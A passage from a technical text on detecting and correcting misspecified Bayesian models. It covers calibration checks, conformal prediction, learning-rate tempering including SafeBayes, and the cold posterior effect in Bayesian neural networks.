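A faulty computation can also make a check fail, for instance if a variational approximation is too narrow. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a test for such faults:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from the model with that value.
3. Run the algorithm on the dataset to get L posterior samples, and count how many lie below the value from step 1.
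4. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the counts.

The parameter value from step 1 is a draw from the exact posterior for its simulated dataset, so if the algorithm is accurate, every count from 0 to L is equally likely and the histogram is flat. A U shape means the computed posteriors are too narrow on average, a hump means they are too wide, and a slope means they are biased.

This test can't detect misspecification, because the model generates all the data. For the coin with candidates 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, it simulates only coins with those three values, so exact Bayesian updating passes even if the real coin has a probability of 0.9. Talts and colleagues say that the test covers only the computation, and they recommend predictive checks for the model's assumptions. The method in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (Liu, Williams and Hannig, 2025) has a similar limit. It adjusts credible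 regions until they have their stated coverage, which protects against a bad prior only if the likelihood is right.

The standard test can miss serious faults in the computation. An algorithm that ignores the data and returns the prior produces a flat histogram, since the value from step 1 also comes from the prior. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) recommends also ranking a quantity that depends on the data, such as the log-likelihood. This additional ranking exposes the fault.

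Another weakness of the standard test is that it draws parameter values from the prior, which may cover many values that have little to do with the real data. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) instead draws a value from the posterior for the real dataset, simulates new data from it, fits the model to the real and simulated data together, and ranks the value among samples from the new posterior. For a model with 50 groups of five observations, 500 runs of the standard test found no fault in either of two ways of writing the model. The posterior version showed that each gave biased results on one of two test datasets. But the new data still come from the fitted model, so an exact computation passes however wrong the model is.

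King (2026), in *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods*, tested the dating software BEAST 2 on vocabulary from Indo-European languages and DNA from horseflies, with 100 simulated datasets for each. The posterior version of the test indicated good calibration for every parameter in both cases. But when King simulated 1,000 trees from each fitted tree model, which describes how lineages split and die out, the simulated trees differed from those in the posterior. The language trees differed in total length and in the number of sampled languages that were direct ancestors of others. The horsefly trees differed in the relative lengths of their outer and inner branches and in a measure of when the branching happened.

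The differences show that the tree models are wrong, but they are too slight to show that the estimated dates are far off. King concludes that software faults did not produce the earlier dating results, and the calibration test supports only that conclusion. An analysis can also pass the test when the simulated data have almost no effect on its estimates. The estimated age of the language family stayed at about 8,000 years even when the simulated data came from trees that were 6,000 or 13,000 years old.

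### Comparing two posteriors

Held-out checks are difficult when the observations depend strongly on one another, because the held-out part is then not really new. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that needs no held-out data. The test compares the standard posterior with a predictively oriented one, which weights the candidates by how well their combined forecast fits the data. Both should settle on the true parameter value if the model is correct, but the predictively oriented posterior can stay spread over several candidates if the model is wrong. A gap between their forecasts is therefore evidence of misspecification.

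To decide whether the gap is too large, the analyst simulates datasets from the fitted model and computes both posteriors for each. The model fails if the gap on the real data exceeds, say, 95% of the simulated gaps. In simulated regressions, the test detected wrong models more often with larger samples and less often with more parameters. Liu and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate approaches the intended 5% for models that are linear in their parameters. The proof also requires other conditions, including one on how fast the predictively oriented posterior narrows, which they leave for later work.

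The main example is a map of the speed of seismic waves underground, estimated from travel times between sensors. The data were synthetic, with 16 sensors, 256 travel times and a map of 441 cells. The two posteriors looked almost identical when the model had the correct sensor positions, but clearly differed when it had the wrong ones. With the wrong positions, the standard posterior was overconfident near the sensors but wider than the other posterior in the centre of the map.

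The full test would have required solving the wave equations for many simulated datasets, so Liu and colleagues compared the maps by eye. This comparison only doubles the computation needed for the original analysis, but its false-alarm rate is unknown. The example shows that the comparison can reveal a realistic fault, but not how often it would do so in practice.

The test misses some wrong models because they leave no gap between the two posteriors. It detects the error for the fair coin with candidates 0.2 and 0.8, because an equal mixture forecasts better than either candidate. But if the true probability is 0.9 and the highest candidate is 0.75, the best mixture puts all its weight on 0.75, and both posteriors settle there. A model that assumes too much noise will probably pass the test too, since mixing forecasts can only make them wider.

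### What detection costs

All tests on held-out data can miss a fault that affects only a small region of inputs. If a region has probability p, the chance that n independent points all fall outside it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one point inside, this must be at most 0.05, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

A random test set needs about 300 labelled points to have a 95% chance of including at least one from a region that holds 1% of the data distribution, and about 30,000 for a region that holds 0.01%. Similarly, if a model makes no serious errors on 300 held-out points, that only rules out serious-error rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence.

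One point in the region is seldom enough, because even a perfect 95% interval misses one outcome in 20, so the table also gives the number of labelled points needed for a 95% chance of getting ten in the region. The last column gives the sample size at which the drop in average coverage equals two standard errors, assuming that the intervals always miss inside the region and have 95% coverage elsewhere.

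| Probability of the region | One point inside | Ten points inside | Visible drop in average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1,570 | 2,100 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 15,700 | 210,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 157,000 | 21 million |

Average coverage is therefore a poor way to detect rare failures. If the analyst can name a suspect region in advance, such as satellite images with heavy cloud, it takes much less work to collect ten labelled examples directly from it.

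### Conformal prediction

Held-out errors can also set the width of the intervals. In split conformal prediction, the analyst fits any model f̂ to one part of the data and computes the absolute residuals on the m points in the other part. For intervals with coverage 1 − α, the half-width q is the residual with rank ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉, counting from the smallest and rounding up:

$$C(x) = \left[\hat f(x) - q,\ \hat f(x) + q\right]$$

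With 99 held-out points and a target of 95%, q is the 95th smallest residual. If a new point comes from the same distribution, its residual is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when ranked with the 99 held-out residuals. It is therefore no larger than q with a probability of at least 95%, even if the model is wrong.

The members of the earlier ensemble of five share an error of 0.2. If the outcomes have no noise, an interval of about two spreads either side of the ensemble's average extends 0.2 each way and contains the truth a little less than half the time. Conformal prediction would widen the interval to about 0.27 each way, which restores 95% coverage. The average prediction would still be off by 0.2, and the coverage is no longer guaranteed if the new inputs come from a different distribution.

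The guarantee also holds only on average over inputs. For the line fitted to a parabola, q is about 0.24, and coverage at x = 0 is still about 78%. Barber, Candès and colleagues give the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure (*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, 2019). If patients under 25 are at most 5% of the total, intervals with 95% average coverage could be wrong for all of them, as long as coverage is high enough for older patients.

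Ideally, the intervals would have 95% coverage for each input separately. Barber and colleagues restate a proof that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. If the inputs are continuous, the sample almost certainly contains no other point with the same input x. The outcomes at x could then differ completely from those at neighbouring inputs, and no finite dataset could rule that out. Without such assumptions, a method that guarantees coverage must give intervals of infinite average length at almost every input. Assuming that outcomes change smoothly with the input avoids this, but the guarantee then holds only in the limit as the sample grows. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes similar impossibility results for intervals around the average or median outcome at each input.

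A weaker goal is 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. Raising the average coverage to 1 − αδ, with α = 5%, achieves this, because a miss rate above α in any such group would push the overall miss rate above αδ. For groups of 10%, that means 99.5% intervals, which are 43% wider than 95% intervals if the errors are normal. Barber and colleagues prove that no method with this guarantee can do substantially better. For groups of 1%, the intervals need 99.95% coverage and are infinitely wide with fewer than 1,999 held-out points.

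The guarantee becomes feasible if the analyst lists a limited number of groups in advance, such as age bands, and computes q separately for each. Each group then needs at least 19 held-out points for a finite 95% interval. The analyst can also scale the residuals by the ensemble's spread, which widens the intervals where the members disagree and keeps the guarantee on average. This improves coverage for individual inputs only to the extent that the spread follows the actual errors.

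## Choosing how strongly the data should count

Conformal prediction widens the forecast intervals and leaves the posterior unchanged. An analyst who needs the posterior, for instance to report a parameter, can instead give the data less weight. This can correct an interval that is too narrow for the KL-closest model, and it can also help when the posterior fails to settle on that model. However, it does not bring that model closer to the truth.

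### The tempered posterior

A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate:

$$p_\eta(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\, p(D \mid \theta)^{\eta}$$

Statisticians call a posterior whose likelihood is raised to a power η a power, fractional or generalized posterior. It equals the standard posterior at η = 1 and the prior at η = 0. Values of η above 1 make it sharper than the standard posterior, which can improve the forecasts of neural networks.

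Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, illustrate the effect with a normal mean. The model assumes that the data have an unknown mean θ and a known standard deviation s, and the prior on θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. If ȳ is the average of n observations, the tempered posterior is

$$N\!\left(\frac{\eta n}{s^2 + \eta n}\,\bar y,\ \ \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \eta n}\right)$$

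Apart from its effect on ȳ, the sample size affects the posterior only through the product ηn. At η = 0.25, 100 observations therefore give the same posterior width as 25 observations at η = 1.

If η stays fixed as the data accumulate, the posterior still concentrates on the KL-closest model, but more slowly, because the expected log odds in that model's favour grow by ηΔ per observation instead of Δ. For the coin that gave 90 heads in 100 tosses, η = 0.25 reduces the odds for 0.75 over 0.5 from seven trillion to one to about 1,600 to one, and the forecast stays at 0.75. For the fair coin with candidates 0.2 and 0.8, one candidate still has more than 99% of the posterior probability in 90% of datasets after 10,000 tosses, compared with 98% of datasets when η = 1.

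For the straight line fitted to a parabola, η = 0.25 doubles the posterior standard deviation. The error at x = 0 is then 3.3 standard deviations at n = 100 and 33 at n = 10,000. A 95% interval around the KL-closest line contains the true height there only if ηn is below about 9, so η must be below about 0.09 at n = 100 and about 0.0009 at n = 10,000.

A fixed η also has little effect on forecasts in large samples. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by McLatchie and others that forecasts made with any bounded η approach those of the maximum-likelihood estimate as the sample grows.

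### A posterior that moves to complex models

In smaller samples, η can greatly affect forecasts. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) simulated each data point by tossing a fair coin. On heads, they drew x uniformly between −1 and 1 and set y to normal noise around zero. On tails, they set x and y to exactly zero. The candidate models were polynomials of every degree up to 50, each with normal noise of constant variance.

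The true average of y is zero at every x, so the candidate closest to the truth in KL divergence is the simplest one, a flat line at zero. Half the points have no noise, so this model's noise variance is half that of the noisy points. The prior gave this model substantial weight.

With 100 points, about half of them at (0, 0), the standard posterior fitted a curve to the noise, even though the points at (0, 0) lie exactly on the right line. As the sample grew, it put most of its weight on polynomials of higher and higher degree. When Grünwald and van Ommen left out the points at (0, 0), the remaining noise was constant, as the model assumes, and the standard posterior made very good forecasts.

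The main experiment replaced the powers of x with 50 independent normal inputs, only four of which affected the outcome. As before, half the points had zeros for every input and for the outcome. Over the first 100 points, the standard posterior's squared error was on average about three times that of the best model, and its forecasts were overconfident. The posterior recovered in larger samples, but with 100 inputs it needed much more data to do so. When the model was correct, the extra inputs made almost no difference.

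Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the wrong-model case to be "evil". The problem was smaller but still present when they added a little noise to the easy points. The standard posterior gave good results when they fixed the noise variance well above its KL-closest value.

### Hypercompression

The standard posterior fails here because a mixture of bad models can have a lower log loss than the best single model. High-degree polynomials bend towards the noisy points, so they need less noise variance to explain them. The many points at x = 0 keep all these curves close to zero there, but the curves differ elsewhere. Their averaged forecast is therefore narrow at x = 0 and wide at other values of x, which matches the spread of the data. No single candidate can do this, because each assumes the same noise variance everywhere.

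The mixture can have a much lower log loss at x = 0 than the KL-closest model, which has a noise variance of 1/40, or a standard deviation of 0.158. If the mixture's forecast there had a standard deviation of 0.05, its log loss would be lower by ln(0.158/0.05) = 1.15 per point. Half the points are at x = 0, so the mixture's log loss could be up to 1.15 higher on each of the other points without being higher overall.

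Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a lower log loss corresponds to a shorter code for the data. In one run, the mixture's total log loss after about 90 points was more than 30 below that of the best single model. If the model and prior were right, a gap of K or more would have a probability of at most e^(−K), which is less than one in ten trillion for K = 30.

Among single models with the same normal noise, a lower expected log loss means a lower squared error, as it did for the lines fitted to the parabola. This does not hold for a mixture, which can have a low log loss because its spread is right even though its average curve is wrong. In this example, a user who only wants a low log loss has no reason to temper the posterior.

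Barron showed in a 1998 paper that, with enough prior weight near the KL-closest model, the expected total log loss of the standard posterior's forecasts is at most slightly higher than that model's, even if every candidate is wrong. So the posterior's weight can stay away from that model only if a mixture of other models forecasts about as well or better.

The usual consistency theorems do not rule this out, because they apply only to model classes of limited complexity. De Blasi and Walker (2013) give one of the weakest conditions. It must be possible to divide the class into small groups of similar models so that the groups' prior weights, each raised to a power α below one half, have a finite sum. A total prior weight of 0.01 spread evenly over a million groups gives a sum of 10,000 at α = 0.25.

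Grünwald and van Ommen, in *Supplementary material of “Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models”*, prove that their regression violates this condition if the number of inputs is unlimited. The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of inputs, while the prior weight of the larger models falls much more slowly. The theorem does apply with 50 or 100 inputs, which is consistent with the posterior's eventual recovery. They have no proof that the posterior would never recover with unlimited inputs, although Grünwald and Langford proved such a failure for a more artificial classification problem.

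### SafeBayes

If η is small enough, the tempered posterior is the standard posterior for a different model, and that model is correct. Let p(x, y) be the true distribution and θ\* the KL-closest parameter. The new model is

$$q_\theta(x, y) = p(x, y) \left(\frac{p(y \mid x, \theta)}{p(y \mid x, \theta^*)}\right)^{\eta}$$

At θ = θ\* the ratio is 1, so the new model contains the truth. The factors the analyst doesn't know are the same for every θ, so they cancel in Bayes' rule and leave the original likelihood raised to the power η. The argument requires each q_θ to have total probability at most one, which holds only for η up to some critical value.

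In *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, de Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2020) prove that the critical value for a normal mean is the assumed variance divided by the true variance. If the model assumes a standard deviation of 1 and the true one is 2, the critical value is 0.25. They also prove that a broad family of regressions, including logistic regression, has a critical value above zero under certain conditions, mainly that the model can match the true average outcome at every input and that extreme outcomes are exponentially rare.

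The critical value depends on the unknown truth, so the analyst has to estimate a suitable η from the data. SafeBayes, which Grünwald proposed in 2012, does this as follows:

1. Choose a grid of values for η. Grünwald and van Ommen used 25 values, starting at 1 and shrinking by a factor of 2^(1/3) each time, down to 1/256.
2. For each η and each data point i, compute the tempered posterior from the points before i.
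3. Calculate the expected log loss on point i of a single model drawn at random from that posterior.
4. Add up the losses over all the points, and keep the η with the smallest total.

Drawing one candidate at random prevents hypercompression from lowering the score. For the fair coin, an equal mixture of the 0.2 and 0.8 candidates has a log loss of 0.69 per toss, but a candidate drawn at random has an expected loss of 0.92. A posterior therefore gets a low total loss only if it puts most of its weight on models that forecast well individually. Scoring the mixture instead tends to select an η close to 1, where hypercompression is strongest.

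In the polynomial example with 100 points, SafeBayes selected an η of about 0.4, and the resulting posterior forecast very well. In the main experiment, SafeBayes quickly found the right number of inputs, and raising the maximum from 50 to 100 hardly affected its performance. It needed about twice as many points to reach the same error as in the version with a correct model, which is reasonable because half the points carry almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than the standard posterior.

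Two familiar ways of choosing η gave very poor forecasts on the same data: empirical Bayes, which maximises the probability of the observed data, and leave-one-out cross-validation with log loss. Cross-validation with squared error found a value of η that gave accurate forecasts, but it can't show whether the posterior's estimate of its own error is right.

The gains on real data have been smaller. De Heide and colleagues compared SafeBayes with a standard Bayesian lasso, a regression whose prior favours small coefficients. SafeBayes reduced the mean squared error on test data by 2% for daily maximum temperatures in Seattle (from 6.16 to 6.04) and by 5% for nitrogen dioxide levels in London (from 1,201 to 1,142).

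SafeBayes is also slow, since a dataset of 100 points and a grid of 25 values of η require 2,500 posteriors. The η it selects depends on the order of the data, even when that order is meaningless. The available proof assumes that no candidate's likelihood exceeds another's by more than a fixed factor, and it covers an average of the successive posteriors rather than the final one.

If the goal is to understand the data, Grünwald and van Ommen recommend using SafeBayes mainly as a diagnostic. An η well below 1 shows that something is wrong with the model. In their example, the natural revision would be to let the noise vary with x.

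### Other rules for the learning rate

Most other rules try to correct the posterior's width:

- Lyddon and others (2019) match the bootstrap. They choose η so that the posterior's spread in large samples resembles that of estimates from randomly reweighted data. With H and J as before, the formula is η = tr(HJ⁻¹H)/tr(H), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.
- Holmes and Walker (2017) match the expected information. They choose η so that one real observation moves the tempered posterior away from the prior as much, on average, as one simulated observation would move the standard posterior.
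- Syring and Martin (2019) target coverage. They resample the dataset, compute a credible interval from each resample, and count how often it contains the estimate from the full dataset. If that happens too rarely they lower η, and if it happens too often they raise it.
- Miller and Dunson (2018) coarsen the data, which means that they condition on data close to those observed instead of on the exact values, and Jewson lists the result among the tempered posteriors.

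These rules can give very different answers. The table compares four of them for a normal mean when the model assumes a standard deviation of 1, the true standard deviation is 2, the prior is nearly flat and the sample is large.

| Rule | Learning rate | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard posterior) | 1 | 67% |
| SafeBayes | 1 | 67% |
| Matching expected information | close to 1 | about 67% |
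| Matching the bootstrap | 0.25 | 95% |
| Targeting coverage | 0.25 | 95% |

SafeBayes leaves η at 1 because the centre of the posterior does not depend on η when the prior is flat. Lowering η would only scatter the random draws more widely and increase their log loss. Matching the expected information gives

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{1 + v}{4 + v}}$$

where v is the average squared distance between θ\* and a draw from the prior. This approaches 1 for a very wide prior. Even for a prior concentrated on θ\* it only falls to 0.5, which gives a coverage of 83%.

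*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, by Wu and Martin, used simulations to test the four rules in the table. For estimating a normal mean with the wrong variance, all four did well when the error in the variance was small. As that error grew, coverage fell for SafeBayes and for matching the expected information, but stayed at 95% for the other two.

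The second test was a linear regression with four inputs, in which the true noise depended on one of them. In the most extreme version, the noise had a standard deviation of 1 for the highest 5% of that input's values, 0.1 for the middle 90% and 0.01 for the lowest 5%. When the noise varied strongly, only the rule that targets coverage reached 95% coverage. The other rules often fell far short, especially in small samples. The squared error of the estimates was about the same for all four rules, so the choice of η mainly affected the width of the intervals. When the noise had heavy tails but did not depend on the inputs, all four rules came close to 95% coverage, though matching the bootstrap gave intervals that were slightly too narrow in small samples.

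All four rules failed in a medical example. Wu and Martin used logistic regression to estimate how much a diagnostic measure must improve before patients are more likely than not to report feeling better, but the true probability followed a differently shaped curve. In the mildest case, coverage was reasonable but worsened as the sample grew. In the two more severe cases, it was poor under every rule. The model's best-fitting threshold differed from the true one, and changing η does not change which threshold fits best.

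They conclude that targeting coverage is the best of the four for credible intervals, though nobody has proved that it works in general. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) notes that it also takes a lot of computation, even in simple applications, because the analyst has to fit the model to many resamples for each candidate value of η.

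Lee and colleagues propose treating η as unknown and giving it its own prior. The analyst splits the data into a training part and a calibration part, computes the tempered posterior from the training part, and gives more weight to values of η that predict the calibration part well. Predicting all the calibration outcomes jointly favours posteriors that cover θ\*, while predicting them one at a time favours good forecasts. This produces a distribution over η, so the uncertainty about the parameter includes the uncertainty about η.

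For a normal mean with a nearly flat prior and unlimited calibration data, the joint version favours the η that makes the posterior standard deviation equal to the training estimate's distance from θ\*. The interval is therefore wider when the training sample happens to give an estimate further from θ\*. With that much calibration data the analyst could estimate θ\* directly, so the method is of more practical interest when calibration data are limited.

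### One number for every direction

A learning rate η scales the whole posterior covariance matrix by 1/η, giving H⁻¹/(ηn). The sampling error of the estimate has the sandwich covariance H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n. The two are equal only if J = H/η, which means J must differ from H by the same factor in every direction. As Jewson notes, a single learning rate cannot in general make the two covariances match for all parameters.

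Suppose a model estimates the means of two equally large groups and assumes a standard deviation of 1 in both. The true standard deviations are 2 in group A and 0.5 in group B. Correct intervals would need η = 0.25 for A and η = 4 for B.

| Learning rate | Coverage of a 95% interval, group A | Coverage of a 95% interval, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95% | nearly 100%, with an interval four times too wide |
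| 1 | 67% | 99.99% |
| 2.125 (matching the bootstrap) | 50% | 99.3% |
| 4 | 38% | 95% |

Choosing the value that matches the bootstrap gives an average of the two ideal values, which makes the interval for group A even worse than under the standard posterior. An analyst who is mainly worried about overconfidence could use the smallest value that is ideal for any important parameter, and accept that other intervals will be too wide.

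The sandwich covariance would correct both intervals here, but it cannot replace SafeBayes in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, where the problem is that the posterior is centred in the wrong place. The sandwich covariance usually leaves the centre unchanged. A small η moves it by giving the prior more influence.

### An interval that stops shrinking

For any fixed η, an interval shrinks to zero width as the data accumulate. Nachman and Thaler (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Likelihood*, instead let the effective learning rate fall as the evidence against the model grows. They work with confidence intervals from the likelihood ratio

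$$\Lambda(\theta) = 2\left[\ln p(D \mid \hat\theta) - \ln p(D \mid \theta)\right]$$

The standard interval contains every θ for which Λ is below a threshold. Nachman and Thaler first divide Λ by a measure of how badly the best-fitting model fits. In the simplest version, they sort the observations into B bins and compute

$$\hat\gamma = \max\left(1,\ \frac{1}{B - k - 1} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{(n_b - \nu_b)^2}{\nu_b}\right)$$

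where n_b is the number of observations in bin b, ν_b is the number that the fitted model predicts, and k is the number of fitted parameters. Dividing by γ̂ has the same effect as setting η = 1/γ̂. If the model is right, γ̂ stays close to 1 and the interval is nearly unchanged. If the model is wrong, γ̂ eventually grows in proportion to n, so the effective sample size n/γ̂ levels off and the interval stops shrinking. The Particle Data Group, which averages published measurements in particle physics, widens its error bars in a similar way when measurements disagree.

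In the first example, the model assumes a standard deviation of 1 but the true one is 1.3, so the standard 68% interval for the mean contains the true mean 56% of the time. With 50 bins, the half-width of the new interval levels off at 0.084, as if there were only about 140 observations. Its coverage exceeds 68% from roughly 100 observations onwards and approaches 100% as more are added.

The floor is unnecessary in this case because the sample mean is unbiased. At n = 10,000, the mean's typical error is 0.013, less than a sixth of the floor. The floor also depends on the number of bins, which is arbitrary. Doubling that number would lower the floor to about 0.059.

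Their second example, which does have a bias, used simulated electron–positron collisions. They estimated the strong coupling constant, which sets the strength of the force between quarks, while holding two other parameters of the simulation at wrong values. The true value was 0.16, but the estimates centred on about 0.156. Instead of binning the data, they trained a classifier to distinguish the data from simulations of the fitted model, and calculated γ̂ from how well it did so. At 25,000 events γ̂ was about 52, which made the interval about seven times wider than the standard one. The wider interval contained 0.16, while the standard interval was narrow and centred on the wrong value. The effective sample size was still rising slowly, from about 180 at 500 events to 480 at 25,000. Each result is a median over only 25 simulated experiments.

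Whether the floor covers the truth depends on the size of the misfit relative to the bias, and the two are only loosely related when a straight line is fitted to a parabola. Nachman and Thaler allow other measures of fit, so suppose the analyst divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into equal bins and tests whether the average residual in each bin is zero. The table gives the half-width at which the 95% interval for the line's height levels off.

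| Number of bins | Floor at x = 0 (error 0.167) | Floor at x = 2 (error 2.17) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.173 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.101 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.08 |

At x = 0, the interval barely contains the truth with four bins and misses it with ten or more. At x = 2, it misses widely in every case, because the fit between 0 and 1 carries no information about the curve beyond that range. The floor is still better than any fixed η, under which both intervals would eventually shrink to zero width, but it does not reliably limit the error.

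Nachman and Thaler acknowledge that the interval can have too little coverage if the bias is large, though they expect the shortfall to be smaller than for the standard interval. That advantage disappears if the bias doesn't worsen the model's fit. If a balance always reads 0.2 grams too high and the model assumes it is accurate, the model still fits the readings perfectly, but with the wrong weight. γ̂ therefore stays close to 1, and the interval shrinks around the wrong weight as fast as the standard one.

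## Setting the temperature of a Bayesian neural network

Most of the misspecified models so far needed a flatter posterior, with η below 1, but neural networks seemed to need a sharper one. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found that image and text classifiers predicted much better with a sharper posterior over their weights. They called this the cold posterior effect because sharpening the posterior means setting the temperature, T = 1/η, below 1.

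### Two ways to apply a temperature

An analyst can temper only the likelihood, as in the previous section, or the likelihood and the prior together:

$$p_{\text{full}}(\theta \mid D) \propto \big[p(\theta)\, p(D \mid \theta)\big]^{1/T}$$

Suppose four observations with a noise variance of 1 average 1, and the prior on their mean is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The standard posterior has mean 0.8 and variance 0.2. At T = 0.1, tempering only the likelihood gives mean 0.98 and variance 0.024, while full tempering gives mean 0.8 and variance 0.02. Both narrow the posterior, but tempering only the likelihood also moves its peak towards the data.

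Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, notes that with normal priors, tempering the full posterior and tempering only the likelihood differ only in the prior variance. Full tempering at T = 0.1 with a prior variance of 1 is the same as tempering the likelihood at the same temperature with a prior variance of 0.1. At T = 0, full tempering keeps only the most probable weights, which are also the target of ordinary training with weight decay.

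### The original experiment

Wenzel and colleagues used full tempering. They mainly tested a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They drew networks from the posterior with a sampler that adds noise to ordinary gradient training, and averaged the forecasts of 27 of them. At T = 1 the average classified 88.2% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 92.2% for a single network trained normally. Accuracy and log loss both improved greatly once T fell below 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 the average beat the single network. For a network that judged whether film reviews were positive, the best T was between about 0.01 and 0.2.

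Setting T to 0.01 amounts to counting each photograph as a hundred independent ones, which is hard to justify if the model is right. Wenzel and colleagues also found that earlier papers had often used cold posteriors without drawing attention to the fact, in one case because of a programming mistake.

### Sampling errors and data augmentation

The sampler was a plausible cause, since it computes gradients from small batches of data and skips a step that would correct its errors. Wenzel and colleagues compared it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which takes neither shortcut. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, simulates its path over the surface defined by the log posterior, and accepts or rejects the end point. On small networks and synthetic data, the two methods agreed closely, and both did best at T = 1.

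In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on full-sized networks. They used 512 specialised processors, and the CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. At T = 1 the sampled networks reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for an ensemble of 50 networks and 83.4% for a single network. On the film reviews they tried six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss.

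These runs didn't use data augmentation, which shows the network randomly flipped and cropped versions of each photograph. To test whether this explained the difference, Izmailov and colleagues reran the original sampler with and without augmentation, using two ways of normalising the signals inside the network.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 | Log loss at T = 1 | Log loss at T = 0.1 |
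|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Filter response | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Filter response | no | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The colder posterior was better only with data augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that augmentation gives the network more data than the likelihood accounts for, so a lower temperature may be reasonable. It is unclear how much lower, because ten crops of one photograph carry less information than ten different photographs.

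Wenzel and colleagues had doubted this explanation, partly because the film-review model used no augmentation and still did better at temperatures below 1. But Izmailov and colleagues ran the same code with its default settings and got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, not the reported 81%. The effect on film reviews therefore seems to depend on the sampler's settings. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation or batch normalisation, Wenzel and colleagues found that lowering the temperature raised accuracy only from 87.1% to 87.8% and did not improve log loss.

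### Labels that are cleaner than the model assumes

Aitchison's explanation is that the people who build image collections leave out ambiguous pictures. Suppose S people label each picture, and it enters the dataset only if they all agree. The probability that all of them choose label y is

$$p(y \mid x, \theta)^S$$

which is the ordinary likelihood at T = 1/S. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, a single label favours the first by 1.5 to 1, and three matching labels favour it by 3.4 to 1.

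In simulations of this process, the best T fell roughly in line with 1/S. Aitchison then used Galaxy Zoo, a collection of galaxy images with about 50 labels each, and compared 12,500 random images with the 12,500 on which the labellers agreed most. Lowering T changed the test error and log loss by a factor of about three on the high-agreement images, but by only about 20% on the random ones.

Another test used a version of CIFAR-10 with about 50 labels per photograph. The cold posterior effect was strong with one label per photograph and almost disappeared with all the labels. This is weaker evidence, because 50 matching labels raise the likelihood to the 50th power, which already has the same effect as setting T to 0.02. Any explanation in which the standard likelihood undercounts the evidence would predict the same result. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) adds that curation explains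 only part of the effect.

Adlam and others (2020) and Kapoor and others (2022) connect the temperature to the amount of noise in the outcomes. Raising a normal density with variance σ² to the power 1/T gives, apart from a constant, a normal density with variance Tσ². If a regression assumes a noise standard deviation of 1 and the true value is 0.3, a T of 0.09 corrects it. Ng, van der Heide and colleagues (2024), in *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*, build on this idea by splitting the tempered likelihood into two factors, which for a classifier are

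$$p(y \mid x, \theta)^{1/T} = \frac{p(y \mid x, \theta)^{1/T}}{\sum_k p(k \mid x, \theta)^{1/T}} \times \sum_k p(k \mid x, \theta)^{1/T}$$

The fraction is a more confident version of the same classifier. At T = 0.5, it turns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.99 and 0.01. The remaining sum is 0.82 when the original probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, but only 0.5 when both are 0.5. A cold posterior therefore gives more weight to networks that are confident about the training images, whichever class they predict. At T = 1/S, the sum is also the probability that Aitchison's S labellers agree, so curation and low label noise lead to the same formula. Aitchison found that random errors in the labels removed the effect and eventually reversed it, which fits both explanations.

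### Poor priors

Wenzel and colleagues drew networks from their prior, which gave every weight an independent standard normal distribution. Each network assigned most of its probability to the same few classes for every photograph. Few people would defend such a prior, but changing its variance did not remove the cold posterior effect. Izmailov and colleagues found that results at T = 1 varied little across a wide range of prior variances, and that two other prior shapes performed about as well as the normal one.

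No single cause seems to be necessary. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with curation alone, with data augmentation alone, and with the prior alone. A gain at low temperature is therefore weak evidence for any particular cause.

### What a gain from cooling implies

Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, shows that misspecification produces a cold posterior effect only if the standard posterior underfits, which means that another posterior would fit both the training data and new data better. When only the likelihood is tempered, this follows from how the average fit to the training data changes with η = 1/T:

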